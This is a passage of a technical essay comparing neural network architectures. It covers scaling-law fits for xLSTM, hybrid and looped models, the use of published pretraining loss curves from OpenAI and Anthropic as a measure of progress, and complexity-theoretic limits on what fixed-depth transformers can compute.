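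The fits show no sign that xLSTM has a better exponent. With 22 training tokens per parameter, the fitted exponents were 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for xLSTM, and the transformer's was slightly larger at every other ratio the group tried with both designs. If those exponents held, xLSTM's gain would shrink by about a third with every thousandfold increase in compute. A difference of 0.003 is too small to support that forecast, but it also gives no reason to expect the gain to grow.

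For hybrids, the best evidence comes from the Allen Institute for AI, in *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026). The group trained transformers, pure Gated DeltaNet models and hybrids with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. The models had from 60 million to about 1 billion parameters and used the same data and optimizer settings. For each design, the group fitted a scaling law that treats parameters *N* and training tokens *D* separately:

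L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

When all five constants were free to vary, the uncertainties were too wide to separate the designs, and the exponents were statistically indistinguishable. The group then fixed both exponents at 0.22 for every design. The data coefficient *B* was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Because the exponent is so small, the hybrid's 12% lower coefficient means that the transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as much text to make this part of the loss equally small.

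Merrill and colleagues also project that the data saving will grow from about 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion. That projection rests on the looser fit, so the growth is not well established. At 10^22 FLOP, they expect the hybrid's loss to be 0.042 lower, with an interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

They did, however, train one large hybrid, with 7 billion parameters, on about 6 trillion tokens and compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size that the institute had already trained. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, a gain in data efficiency of about 1.5 times. It reached the same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with 49% fewer tokens, a gain of about 2 times.

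Some of the later differences between these two models have other causes. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. But the hybrid had also been adapted to long texts with a newer method. With Olmo 3's method, it scored 76.9, so the change of architecture by itself explains at most 6 of the 14 points.

### Why studies of looping disagree

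Looping saves parameters but not computation. A 12-layer network that runs every layer twice uses about as much computation per token as a 24-layer network. Many of the earlier studies compared this kind of looped network with an ordinary 12-layer one, which gave the looped network twice the compute.

Studies with equal compute have reached different conclusions. *SMELT* summarizes one by Schwethelm and colleagues, which found that *r* passes through a block of a dense transformer improved the model only as much as about r^0.46 separate blocks. By that formula, four passes use as much compute as four separate blocks but help only as much as 1.9. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that dense looped models scaled worse than ordinary dense ones. A looped mixture-of-experts model did better than the ordinary dense transformer, but a mixture-of-experts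 model without looping did better still.

*SMELT* found an advantage for looping because it matched models on more than compute. Its recipe runs the middle half of the layers twice, narrows the network to offset the compute added by the second pass, and adds experts to restore the total number of parameters. In one case the width fell from 1,280 to 1,056 and the experts per layer rose from 192 to 288. The recipe also keeps the memory for the keys and values of earlier tokens nearly constant. In models with up to 54 billion stored parameters, looping saved between 6.8% and 18.0% of training compute, a 1.07- to 1.22-fold gain in compute efficiency. The gain rose with compute over the range tested.

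In *Sparse Layers*, the looped models stored fewer parameters than the models that outperformed them, which may account for much of the disagreement. Outsiders cannot repeat the *SMELT* experiments exactly because the baseline models and training text are internal.

How two designs compare also depends on the type of task. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared a looped model with 1.3 billion stored parameters to an unlooped one with 2.9 billion, at equal training compute. With four or five passes, the smaller model matched the larger one on two reasoning benchmarks but scored lower overall. It also needed more computation to answer.

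### A design whose advantage grows with compute

Apart from *SMELT*, these results mostly fit the common view that a new architecture shifts the whole scaling curve without changing its exponent. A group from New York University and the company Q Labs disputes that view in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026), which tests two changes to the transformer.

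The first is a boundary operator. Chen and colleagues divide the layers into an opening part, a core and a closing part. Before the core and again before the closing part, they replace the vector *h* that each token carries through the network with

Norm(h) + α · e

where Norm rescales *h* to a standard size, *e* is the output of the opening part and α is a constant. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its result to *h*, which therefore gets longer from layer to layer, and the later layers change it proportionally less. Rescaling gives those layers more influence, and adding *e* reminds the network of its input.

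The second change is model growth. Training begins with a shallower network that runs two core blocks, and the number doubles to four somewhere between halfway and four-fifths of the way through. The added blocks can share the old blocks' parameters, which makes the model a looped transformer, or start as copies and then train separately.

The table gives each variant's compute-equivalent gain over a standard transformer on web text with no repeated data. Both values for the looped variant and the first value for growth with shared parameters follow from ratios that Chen and colleagues report.

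| Variant | Gain at 10^18 FLOP | Gain at 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper standard transformer | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator only | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Operator, core runs twice with shared parameters | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Operator, second core with its own parameters | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Operator and growth, shared parameters | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Operator and growth, separate parameters | 1.30 | 1.55 |

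The deeper transformer's gain stays constant as compute increases, so its curve is lower but no steeper. The gain from the boundary operator grows with compute, and it grows faster when model growth is added. Looping twice adds almost nothing to the gain from the operator alone. Only the operator is purely a change of architecture by the definition used here, because growing a network partway through training is also a training method. The figure that best isolates the effect of architecture is therefore 1.25.

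These gains grow slowly with compute. The best variant's gain rises by a factor of 1.19 over a hundredfold increase in compute, which implies an exponent only about 4% larger than the standard transformer's. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would multiply the gain by 1.3. In the MIT experiments, a thousandfold increase multiplied the transformer's gain over the LSTM by 6.9.

Chen and colleagues suggest that an ordinary transformer wastes a growing share of its layers as it gets deeper, and that the best models for larger compute budgets are deeper. One control experiment supports this, because the operator's gain became constant when they enlarged the models only in width. They also estimated how many layers a network needs before its provisional prediction comes close to its final one. At 10^20 FLOP, the estimate was 24 layers with the operator and 20 in a transformer of the same depth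 without it, which suggests that more of the layers were useful with the operator.

Looping became valuable when text was scarce. With 100 million tokens, repeated ten times, the best number of passes rose from about one at the smallest compute budget to about seven at the largest. Looping then matched the best model without looping while using 2.2 times less compute. This is apparently because repeating a block adds depth without adding parameters that can memorize the text.

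### Two comparisons for one model

Chen and colleagues also trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with the operator and growth, using 1.23 × 10^21 FLOP. It scored 0.3865 on CORE, an average over 22 language tasks. GPT-3 13B, an OpenAI transformer from 2020, has an estimated score of 0.3852 and used 2.31 × 10^22 FLOP, so the new model matched it with about 19 times less compute. According to the fitted curves, a standard transformer would need 1.8 times as much compute as the new model to reach the same loss.

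Both statements are true, because they use different baselines. The standard transformer in the second comparison has the same training text as the new model, the same kind of optimizer and equally careful tuning. GPT-3 differs in all of these. If a standard transformer with the new data and recipe needs 1.8 times as much compute as the new model, it needs about 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is less than a tenth of what GPT-3 13B used. So about a factor of ten of the saving has nothing to do with the operator or growth, and only the remaining factor of 1.8 is evidence about the design.

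The design looks somewhat better when measured by CORE scores instead of loss. The fitted curves then differ by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5, depending on the score, which leaves a factor of 5 to 8 for everything else. Chen and colleagues call the comparison with GPT-3 only indicative, because the GPT-3 score is an estimate from a separate evaluation.

The large run also tested the scaling law, because it used eight times more compute than any run used to fit it. Its loss was 0.03 lower than predicted, which is encouraging, but this error is about four times the difference in loss that obscured the operator's better exponent in one of the group's small tests. The gain of 1.8 also depends on extrapolating the standard transformer's curve, because the group did not train a standard transformer at that budget. Extending both curves further gives a gain of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP, which Chen and colleagues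 take as the budget of a modern pretraining run.

### The argument that exponents are fixed

Three months earlier, the MIT physicists Liu and Gore (2026) had argued in *Neural Scaling Universality* that changes of this kind should not affect the exponent. They divide the excess loss into three parts. The first comes from unfinished training and is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, because of the mathematical form of softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. The second comes from representing many concepts in vectors of limited width and is inversely proportional to that width. The third comes from errors that average out across layers and is inversely proportional to the depth.

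These three rules determine how loss falls with compute. The number of parameters *N* grows as width squared times depth. If width and depth grow together, each grows as the cube root of *N*, so the second and third parts of the loss shrink as N^(−1/3). Training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens *D*, so the first part shrinks as D^(−1/3). When a developer scales parameters and data equally, each grows as the square root of compute *C*, so the excess loss falls as C^(−1/6).

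This derivation does not depend on the details of the layers, so Liu and Gore predict that mixture-of-experts and looped transformers will change the coefficients but not the exponents, as long as the three mechanisms still operate.

Their formula fits the published losses of three families of transformers well. But they fixed the exponents in advance for most of these fits, so the agreement shows that the theory is compatible with the data but doesn't rule out other exponents. When they let the exponent for training time vary, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37, close to the predicted one third. The evidence on width and depth is weaker, and they did not test the prediction on any newer designs.

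Other results are mixed. *Sparse Layers* found that loss scales with parameter count at nearly the same exponent in dense transformers (0.076) and looped mixture-of-experts models (0.077). Merrill and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a more expressive network should have better coefficients but the same exponents. But *SMELT* found a gain that grows with compute, and Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Krajewski and colleagues that predicts a growing advantage for mixture-of-experts models over dense ones.

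The gains Chen and colleagues measured rise with compute, but a hundredfold range is too narrow to show whether they will keep rising. A gain that levels off at 2 could look much the same between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP. Training both designs at 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP would help show whether the rise continues. Liu and Gore allow for a better class of scaling laws with different exponents, so clear evidence of a continued rise would limit their theory without refuting all of it.

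### Equal loss, unequal recall

Copying is the standard example of a weakness that average loss can miss. A memory of *b* bits can distinguish at most 2^b different texts, so a network with a fixed memory can't reproduce every text once the texts are long enough. A transformer can instead look up any earlier token.

In 2024 Samy Jelassi, David Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared transformers with state space models in *Repeat After Me: Transformers are Better than State Space Models at Copying*. Merrill and colleagues found a similar gap with newer designs. They gave small models a list of variables, each set to 0 or 1, and asked for the value of one of them. The pure Gated DeltaNet model answered correctly 83% of the time with 64 variables and 68% with 128, while guessing would give 50%. The transformer was nearly perfect and the hybrid was perfect.

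Yet in the same group's scaling study, pure Gated DeltaNet models had a lower loss than transformers at equal compute. Anyone judging by loss alone would have chosen the Gated DeltaNet models, even though they couldn't reliably look up an entry in a list of 128.

The transformer, in turn, failed to track a variable through a long series of changes, which the recurrent network did well, and theorems help explain why. The hybrid could do both tracking and lookup, and it could solve tasks that combined them, such as tracking which entry to look up and then finding it. This depended on the factor of 2 before β in the update formula, which lets the memory reverse the sign of what it holds. Without that factor, the hybrid's accuracy on the hardest version of the combined task fell to 57%.

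Tests on ordinary text show a similar pattern for recall. *Scaling Linear Attention with Sparse State Expansion* (2025) trained 2-billion-parameter models and found that purely recurrent designs still trailed the transformer on retrieval tasks, while a hybrid came close to it. The old objection to state-space models therefore applies much less to the hybrids developers now build, including Nvidia's Nemotron-H and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next.

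### Separating better data from better design

Ho and colleagues could not separate the effects of better data and better algorithms in the historical results. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated them by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public dataset typical of that year. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest dataset is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the latest is Ultra-FineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. They then trained models using recipes and datasets from different years, such as an old recipe with new data.

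They compared these models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because comparing loss would favor models trained on text similar to the test text. At 10^19 FLOP, the improvement in data between 2019 and 2025 raised scores as much as a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and the improvement in models raised them as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two effects were largely independent, since the sum of a fixed effect for the recipe and one for the dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, they equal about a 44-fold increase in compute, and data accounts for roughly two-thirds of that on a logarithmic scale.

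Even the 3.7 includes the effects of better optimizers, learning rate schedules and initial parameter values, so it does not measure architecture alone. It also leaves out the largest architectural change, the transformer, because GPT-2 already was one.

The main doubt is whether the result holds for large models. The experiments used about 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the 10^25 FLOP of a modern run. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity, so it benefits a great deal from the removal of useless text. A large model may learn more from a bigger, less selective collection. They add that the most important work on models may have been whatever made large training runs possible at all, such as keeping them stable. Experiments this small can't detect that benefit. Both points suggest that data matters less, and design more, at the scale of the leading models.

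The benchmarks may also favour the newer datasets. Curators now train classifiers to select text that improves a model's performance, and such text may be especially useful for multiple-choice questions. The 12.0 figure is therefore best read as a result about small models on one kind of test. It is still large enough to undermine any claim about architecture based on comparing two models with different training data.

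### What a fair comparison requires

Unequal tuning can make an architecture look better than another when it isn't. In 2017 Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom used an automated search to tune several recurrent language models and found that a well-tuned standard LSTM outperformed newer designs that their inventors had presented as improvements. Unequal tuning can also hide a real advantage. When Chen and colleagues trained models with the boundary operator using the settings they had tuned for the standard transformer, the better exponent disappeared.

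Outsiders usually can't make the comparison for the most capable systems. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gave no details of the architecture, model size, training compute or dataset, citing competition and safety. Leading developers have rarely disclosed such details since. Companies that release their models' parameters necessarily reveal the architecture, but often not the training data. When a closed model improves suddenly, nobody outside the company can tell whether its architecture changed or whether such a change caused the improvement.

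A convincing test of a new architecture would compare its whole scaling curve with that of the best current transformer, with both trained on the same text and tuned equally. The researchers would report how many settings they tried for each design. They would count every operation, including those in attention, and report stored parameters, memory use and training time, because looped and recurrent models look better or worse depending on which of these is held equal.

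They would repeat runs to show how much the results vary by chance, publish a forecast of how both designs would perform at a much larger budget, and then train both at that budget. Because a model can have a lower loss but worse recall, they would also test retrieval from long texts, factual knowledge and reasoning separately. They would release the code and use public data so that a group with no stake in the new design could repeat the experiment.

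## Prediction error as a common measure across developers

Outsiders cannot run controlled comparisons on closed commercial models, but a developer can publish a model's pretraining loss, or average error in predicting held-out text, without revealing the model's design. Measuring this loss requires no test questions, and it can be done for any architecture that assigns probabilities to text. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models in November 2026, and Anthropic published its own series in December. The two series are good evidence that the companies' newest models predict text much better than those of early 2025, but weak evidence about architecture, because neither company separated the effect of a model's design from the effects of data and compute.

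### Prediction, compression and intelligence

A model that predicts text can also compress it. Arithmetic coding uses the model's probabilities to shorten the file, storing a token with probability *p* in about −log₂ *p* bits. If a model gives the three tokens that come next probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, storing them takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. If another model gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, storing them takes only 4. Anyone with the same model can reverse the procedure and recover the text exactly. Loss is therefore the compressed size of the text per token, apart from the choice of units.

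According to the argument that compression tracks intelligence, a model can save many bits by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases, but to save more, it has to exploit regularities in what the text is about. For example, it can't reliably give a high probability to the last line of a new calculation without doing something equivalent to the calculation. Because people write about nearly everything, a model that keeps lowering its loss should need an ever wider range of abilities.

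OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, relies on this argument in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities, and prompting and later training draw them out. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test set, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written-out reasoning steps. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can monitor their models better.

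These abilities were matched to loss values only after they had appeared. Pachocki concedes that it was not at all clear in advance that they would appear at those values, and Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which ability would appear at which loss. One can therefore predict from a loss of 0.69 that some new ability will appear, but not which one.

An average can also hide whether a model has improved on the tokens that matter. In a 1,000-token passage from a mathematics paper, 990 tokens might be routine and 10 might carry the key steps. If each routine token has a loss of 0.70 and each key token has a loss of 4.0, the average is 0.733. One new model might cut the loss on each key token to 1.0, which raises the probability it assigns to each from about 2% to 37%. Another might leave the loss on those tokens unchanged and reduce the loss on each routine token to 0.67.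 Both models would average 0.703, but only the first would be much better at the mathematics.

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy. If a text repeats a popular error, a model lowers its loss by predicting the error. Predicting human writing can still test for superhuman ability, because text often contains results without the work that produced them. For example, someone can multiply two large primes and print the product followed by the primes. Predicting the primes from the product is far harder than writing that line was.

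### The break in early 2026

OpenAI measured its models' loss, which it calls log-perplexity, on its own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the code as a fixed, held-out snapshot. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November 2026. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.69 for GPT-3.5 to 2.14 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

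*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes the series for METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities. The paper fits two straight lines to loss by release date, excluding the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. It also says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

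In *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous gw criticized the METR analysis for leaving out a more ordinary explanation. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, a model code-named Spud combined two years of research, as OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described it. The company could then use the computing capacity it had accumulated in the meantime. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra left time for another large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months. gw does not claim this explanation is certain, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat.

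OpenAI's own values partly support this explanation. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, had a loss of 0.876, lower than that of the later o3. If we date GPT-3.5 to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, loss fell by about 0.05 a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 and by about 0.07 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, so the acceleration across these three models is small.

Three hand-picked points can't replace a fit to the whole series, and they don't show when the second fall happened. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter, thezvi, that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 score similarly. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, so most of the fall came in the months after that and was very steep. Part of it may be OpenAI catching up after a period of releasing models with weaker pretraining than it was capable of.

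Anthropic's series also steepens, though less sharply. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in reply to OpenAI. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 0.279 in February 2025, Claude Mythos Preview had 0.250 in April 2026, and an unreleased model had 0.225 that November. The average rates of decline over these three intervals are about 0.018, 0.025 and 0.043 a year, so the last is about 2.4 times the first. The last rate may be slightly too high, because an unreleased model probably enters the series sooner after training than a released one.

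The two companies' loss curves can be compared only by shape, not by height. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each laboratory measures loss on its own data and in its own units. To choose between the explanations for the break in OpenAI's curve, researchers would need each training run's compute and completion date, and the same models' loss on other kinds of text.

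### Tokenizers and bits per byte

The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of measurement, as Mowshowitz reports, although Mowshowitz himself doubts it. One possible source of such an artifact is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Loss is an average per token, so a tokenizer that cuts the same text into fewer, longer pieces leaves more to predict in each piece and raises the loss. Dividing by the number of bytes removes this effect, because a text has the same number of bytes whichever tokenizer a developer uses:

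bits per byte = (L / ln 2) · (T / B)

Here *L* is the loss per token in natural-logarithm units, *T* is the number of tokens and *B* is the number of bytes. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts the loss to bits.

Suppose a passage of code is 1,000 bytes long. Model P splits it into 300 tokens with an average loss of 0.90 nats per token, and model Q splits it into 250 tokens with an average loss of 1.05. P's total loss is 300 × 0.90 = 270 nats, which is 390 bits, or 0.390 bits per byte. Q's total is 250 × 1.05 = 262.5 nats, which is 379 bits, or 0.379 bits per byte. Q therefore predicts the passage slightly better, even though its loss per token is 17% higher.

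Correcting for tokenizers may matter for OpenAI's curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k, while GPT-4o uses one called o200k, which has about twice as large a vocabulary. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published values do not correct for the switch. If the new tokenizer needed, for example, 5% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per new token would be equivalent to 0.859 per old token, a clear improvement on GPT-4's 0.91. Loss fell by only about 0.07 in total along METR's first line, so an error of 0.045 would make early progress look much too slow and the later acceleration much too large. The switch to o200k would not explain the steep fall during 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

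With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's dataset. The model uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's and had a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that laboratories might need to use bits per byte for future comparisons. They would also need shared datasets, because converting losses to bits per byte corrects only for differences in units.

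### A small, private test set

Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small. The small size is a less serious problem than the content, which is all code, because every model is tested on the same text and an unusually hard passage raises the loss of all of them. OpenAI concedes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they trained on, and the same reasoning applies to later models. A developer that adds more code to its training data can lower the loss on code without changing the architecture, and possibly without improving the model at anything else.

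Contamination is harder to rule out with private code. Even if OpenAI kept the exact files out of training, public libraries may contain near-copies of some passages. If OpenAI's models wrote some of the code, newer models trained on similar output would predict it more easily. A model with training data from 2026 also has an advantage over a 2023 model on code that uses 2026 programming tools, however capable the older model is. Newly written text would rule out leaks, but it would still favor the newest models. Older text would reduce that advantage but is more likely to have leaked.

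None of this is evidence that the curve is wrong, and Anthropic's series makes it less likely that the 2026 fall is only an artifact of OpenAI's dataset. The direction of the change is fairly certain, but the factor of seven is much less certain because it depends on a slow early slope that a modest measurement error could change a great deal.

### Similar loss, different abilities

GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's curve, although almost three years separate them. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. These models write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers use reinforcement learning to make the steps more useful. OpenAI acknowledges that such reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities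 without reducing its perplexity.

Kaplan's figures, as 机器之心 reports them, show the size of the effect by comparing loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score estimated from many benchmarks. The losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
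| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3, yet scores 12 points lower. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3, which is one of Kaplan's main objections to OpenAI's proposal. GPT-5.2 seems to have moved further still. Epoch AI, the research organization that created the original index, gives GPT-5.2 Pro a score of 155.

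In Pachocki's view, pretraining had already created much of the ability that separates GPT-5.2 from GPT-4, and developers spent three years learning to draw it out. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have taught the models things that pretraining had not. Loss figures can't show which explanation is right, because the curve would be flat in either case. Pretraining research could also have advanced without lowering the loss, because a developer can use a more efficient method to train a smaller, cheaper model with the same loss.

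Loss is a better guide to task performance among models from one developer and period. 机器之心 lists the loss and task score of seven Claude models from June to November 2026, including three unreleased ones. Claude Fable 5 had the highest loss, 0.250, and scored 169.9, while the model with the lowest loss, 0.225, scored 186.3. With one exception, the score rose each time the loss fell from one model to the next, and the correlation across the seven is about −0.95.

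That correlation doesn't show that lower loss caused the higher scores. Post-training presumably improved over the same months, and any two quantities that improve steadily will correlate. Mowshowitz likewise asks how much of the link between loss and OpenAI's mathematical results comes from general improvement over time. The three Sonnet models are a useful check because their scores rose by 10.5 points while their loss stayed constant.

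The capability gain that accompanies a given drop in loss also seems to change. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss had fallen roughly 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration on the Epoch index. Anthropic's figures show progress accelerating on its version of the index, but less than in loss. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5, scores rose by about 22 points a year and loss fell by about 0.022 a year. From Fable 5 to the unreleased November model, scores rose by about 39 points a year, about 1.8 times as fast, while loss fell by about 0.060 a year, about 2.8 times as fast.

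Differences in architecture can further weaken the relationship between loss and task performance. For example, pure Gated DeltaNet models had low loss but poor recall. Even within one architecture, a task score may rise suddenly while loss falls smoothly, depending on how researchers score the task.

### What loss can and cannot settle about an architecture

The companies' curves plot loss against time rather than compute, so they can't show how efficient a design is. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often far less. Kaplan says that advances in algorithms have dominated the growth in capability over the past few years. If he is right, much of the fall in Anthropic's loss reflects greater efficiency. But algorithmic progress can include better optimizers and training methods as well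 as better architectures, and Anthropic has not published how much of it came from architecture.

Even with full compute figures, nobody could convert OpenAI's fall in loss into a compute-equivalent gain without knowing the loss floor, which OpenAI says it doesn't know for its code. The fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 removed 29% of the excess loss (the loss above the floor) if the floor is 0.40, and 57% if it is 0.65. If excess loss shrinks with compute at an exponent of 0.1, the first reduction is equivalent to about 32 times more compute and the second to about 5,000 times more. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. That is plausible, but it would mean that equal reductions in loss do not represent equal amounts of progress.

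The measure also depends on a clear boundary between pretraining and later training. Kaplan notes that a developer could move some next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. It could also change how the learning rate declines near the end of pretraining, or add other training objectives. These choices can make the reported loss worse without weakening the finished model. An outsider comparing two architectures by base-model loss might then be comparing models at different stages of training.

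Text diffusion, another of Kaplan's examples, is a real difference in design. A text diffusion model typically starts with noise or blanks and refines a whole passage over several steps, instead of writing it one token at a time. Researchers can usually calculate only an upper bound on such a model's loss. If that bound is lower than a transformer's exact loss on the same text, the diffusion model is the better predictor. If the bound is higher, the comparison is inconclusive, because the true loss may be well below the bound.

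A system that doesn't assign probabilities to text has no loss of this kind. AlphaZero is one example, and a network that controls a robot may be another. A model that predicts video has a prediction error, but its bits per byte can't be compared with a language model's, since much of the information in a video is fine visual detail such as the texture of leaves. Researchers could attach a language model to the video model and measure their combined loss, but the result might depend mostly on the language model. To compare such a system with a transformer, researchers need tasks that both can attempt.

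## What an architecture provably cannot compute

The third sense of "closer" is being free of a barrier, which is something no network of a given design can do, whatever its size or training. Researchers have proved that, if a widely held conjecture is true, a transformer that answers immediately can't solve certain simple problems on long inputs. The older LSTM doesn't have this barrier, and letting a transformer write out intermediate steps removes it but takes extra computation.

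### Depth and sequential steps

Because each transformer layer uses only the vectors from the layer below, the number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another. A network with 80 layers goes through 80 rounds of computation to produce the next token, whether the prompt has 10 words or 100,000. A longer prompt or a wider network only adds work to each round.

Complexity theorists study this kind of computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least *k* of its inputs are 1. Given the inputs 110011, for example, a gate with *k* = 4 outputs 1 and a gate with *k* = 5 outputs 0. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve when, as the input gets longer, their depth stays constant and their size grows no faster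 than some fixed power of the input's length. In the "uniform" version of the class, a simple program must be able to generate the circuit for each input length.

TC⁰ includes some substantial problems, such as adding or multiplying a long list of numbers. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that uniform TC⁰ circuits can reproduce any fixed-depth transformer, as long as the number of digits in its calculations grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. Such a transformer therefore can't solve any problem outside TC⁰. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the proof to far more digits than anyone could use in practice, so higher precision doesn't help. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved a tighter limit for lower precision. If each number has a constant number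 of bits, transformers stay within AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no threshold gates.

### Tracking swaps among five objects

Suppose objects A, B, C, D and E stand in places 1 to 5. Swapping places 1 and 3 gives C B A D E. Swapping 3 and 5 then gives C B E D A, and swapping 2 and 4 gives C D E B A. A recurrent network can keep track of the objects through any number of swaps by storing the current arrangement, one of 120 possible, and updating it after each swap.

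A transformer of fixed depth can't work through a long sequence of steps one at a time, so it needs a shortcut. Some problems have one. For example, we can tell whether a light is on after many flips of a switch by counting the flips, and threshold gates can count them all at once. When objects swap places, the order of the swaps also matters. If A starts in place 1, swapping places 1 and 3 and then 3 and 5 moves it to place 5, but the same swaps in the opposite order leave it in place 3. A more elaborate form of counting still works at constant depth for four objects, but nobody has found one that does for five.

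A constant-depth shortcut for tracking five objects is unlikely to exist. The mathematician David Barrington showed in 1989 that this task is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Such a shortcut would therefore give constant-depth solutions to everything in NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe this is impossible, but they have not proved it. No one has even proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰ (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024, *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*).

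The same structure appears in more familiar tasks, such as running code that swaps variables or following a story in which people trade coins. It also appears in chess if each move is written only as a starting square and a destination. Standard notation also names the piece, which may make the problem easier.

The theorem applies only to inputs above a certain length, which can be very long. A network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal calculated that an idealized transformer with 32 layers, as in some small open models, can solve problems of this type for inputs of up to 107 symbols. With 80 layers, it can handle up to 440,000, so every four additional layers double the length. Adding width is much less effective, because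 the width would have to grow faster than any power of the input's length.

### What written-out steps add

A transformer can read its own earlier output. If it writes down the arrangement after each swap, it can use attention to look up the latest arrangement and apply only the next swap. The text serves as the memory that the network lacks. Merrill and Sabharwal pointed out in 2022 that their theorem does not cover a model that uses its own output in this way.

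*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the computational power a transformer gains from writing intermediate steps depends on how the number of steps grows with the length *n* of the input.

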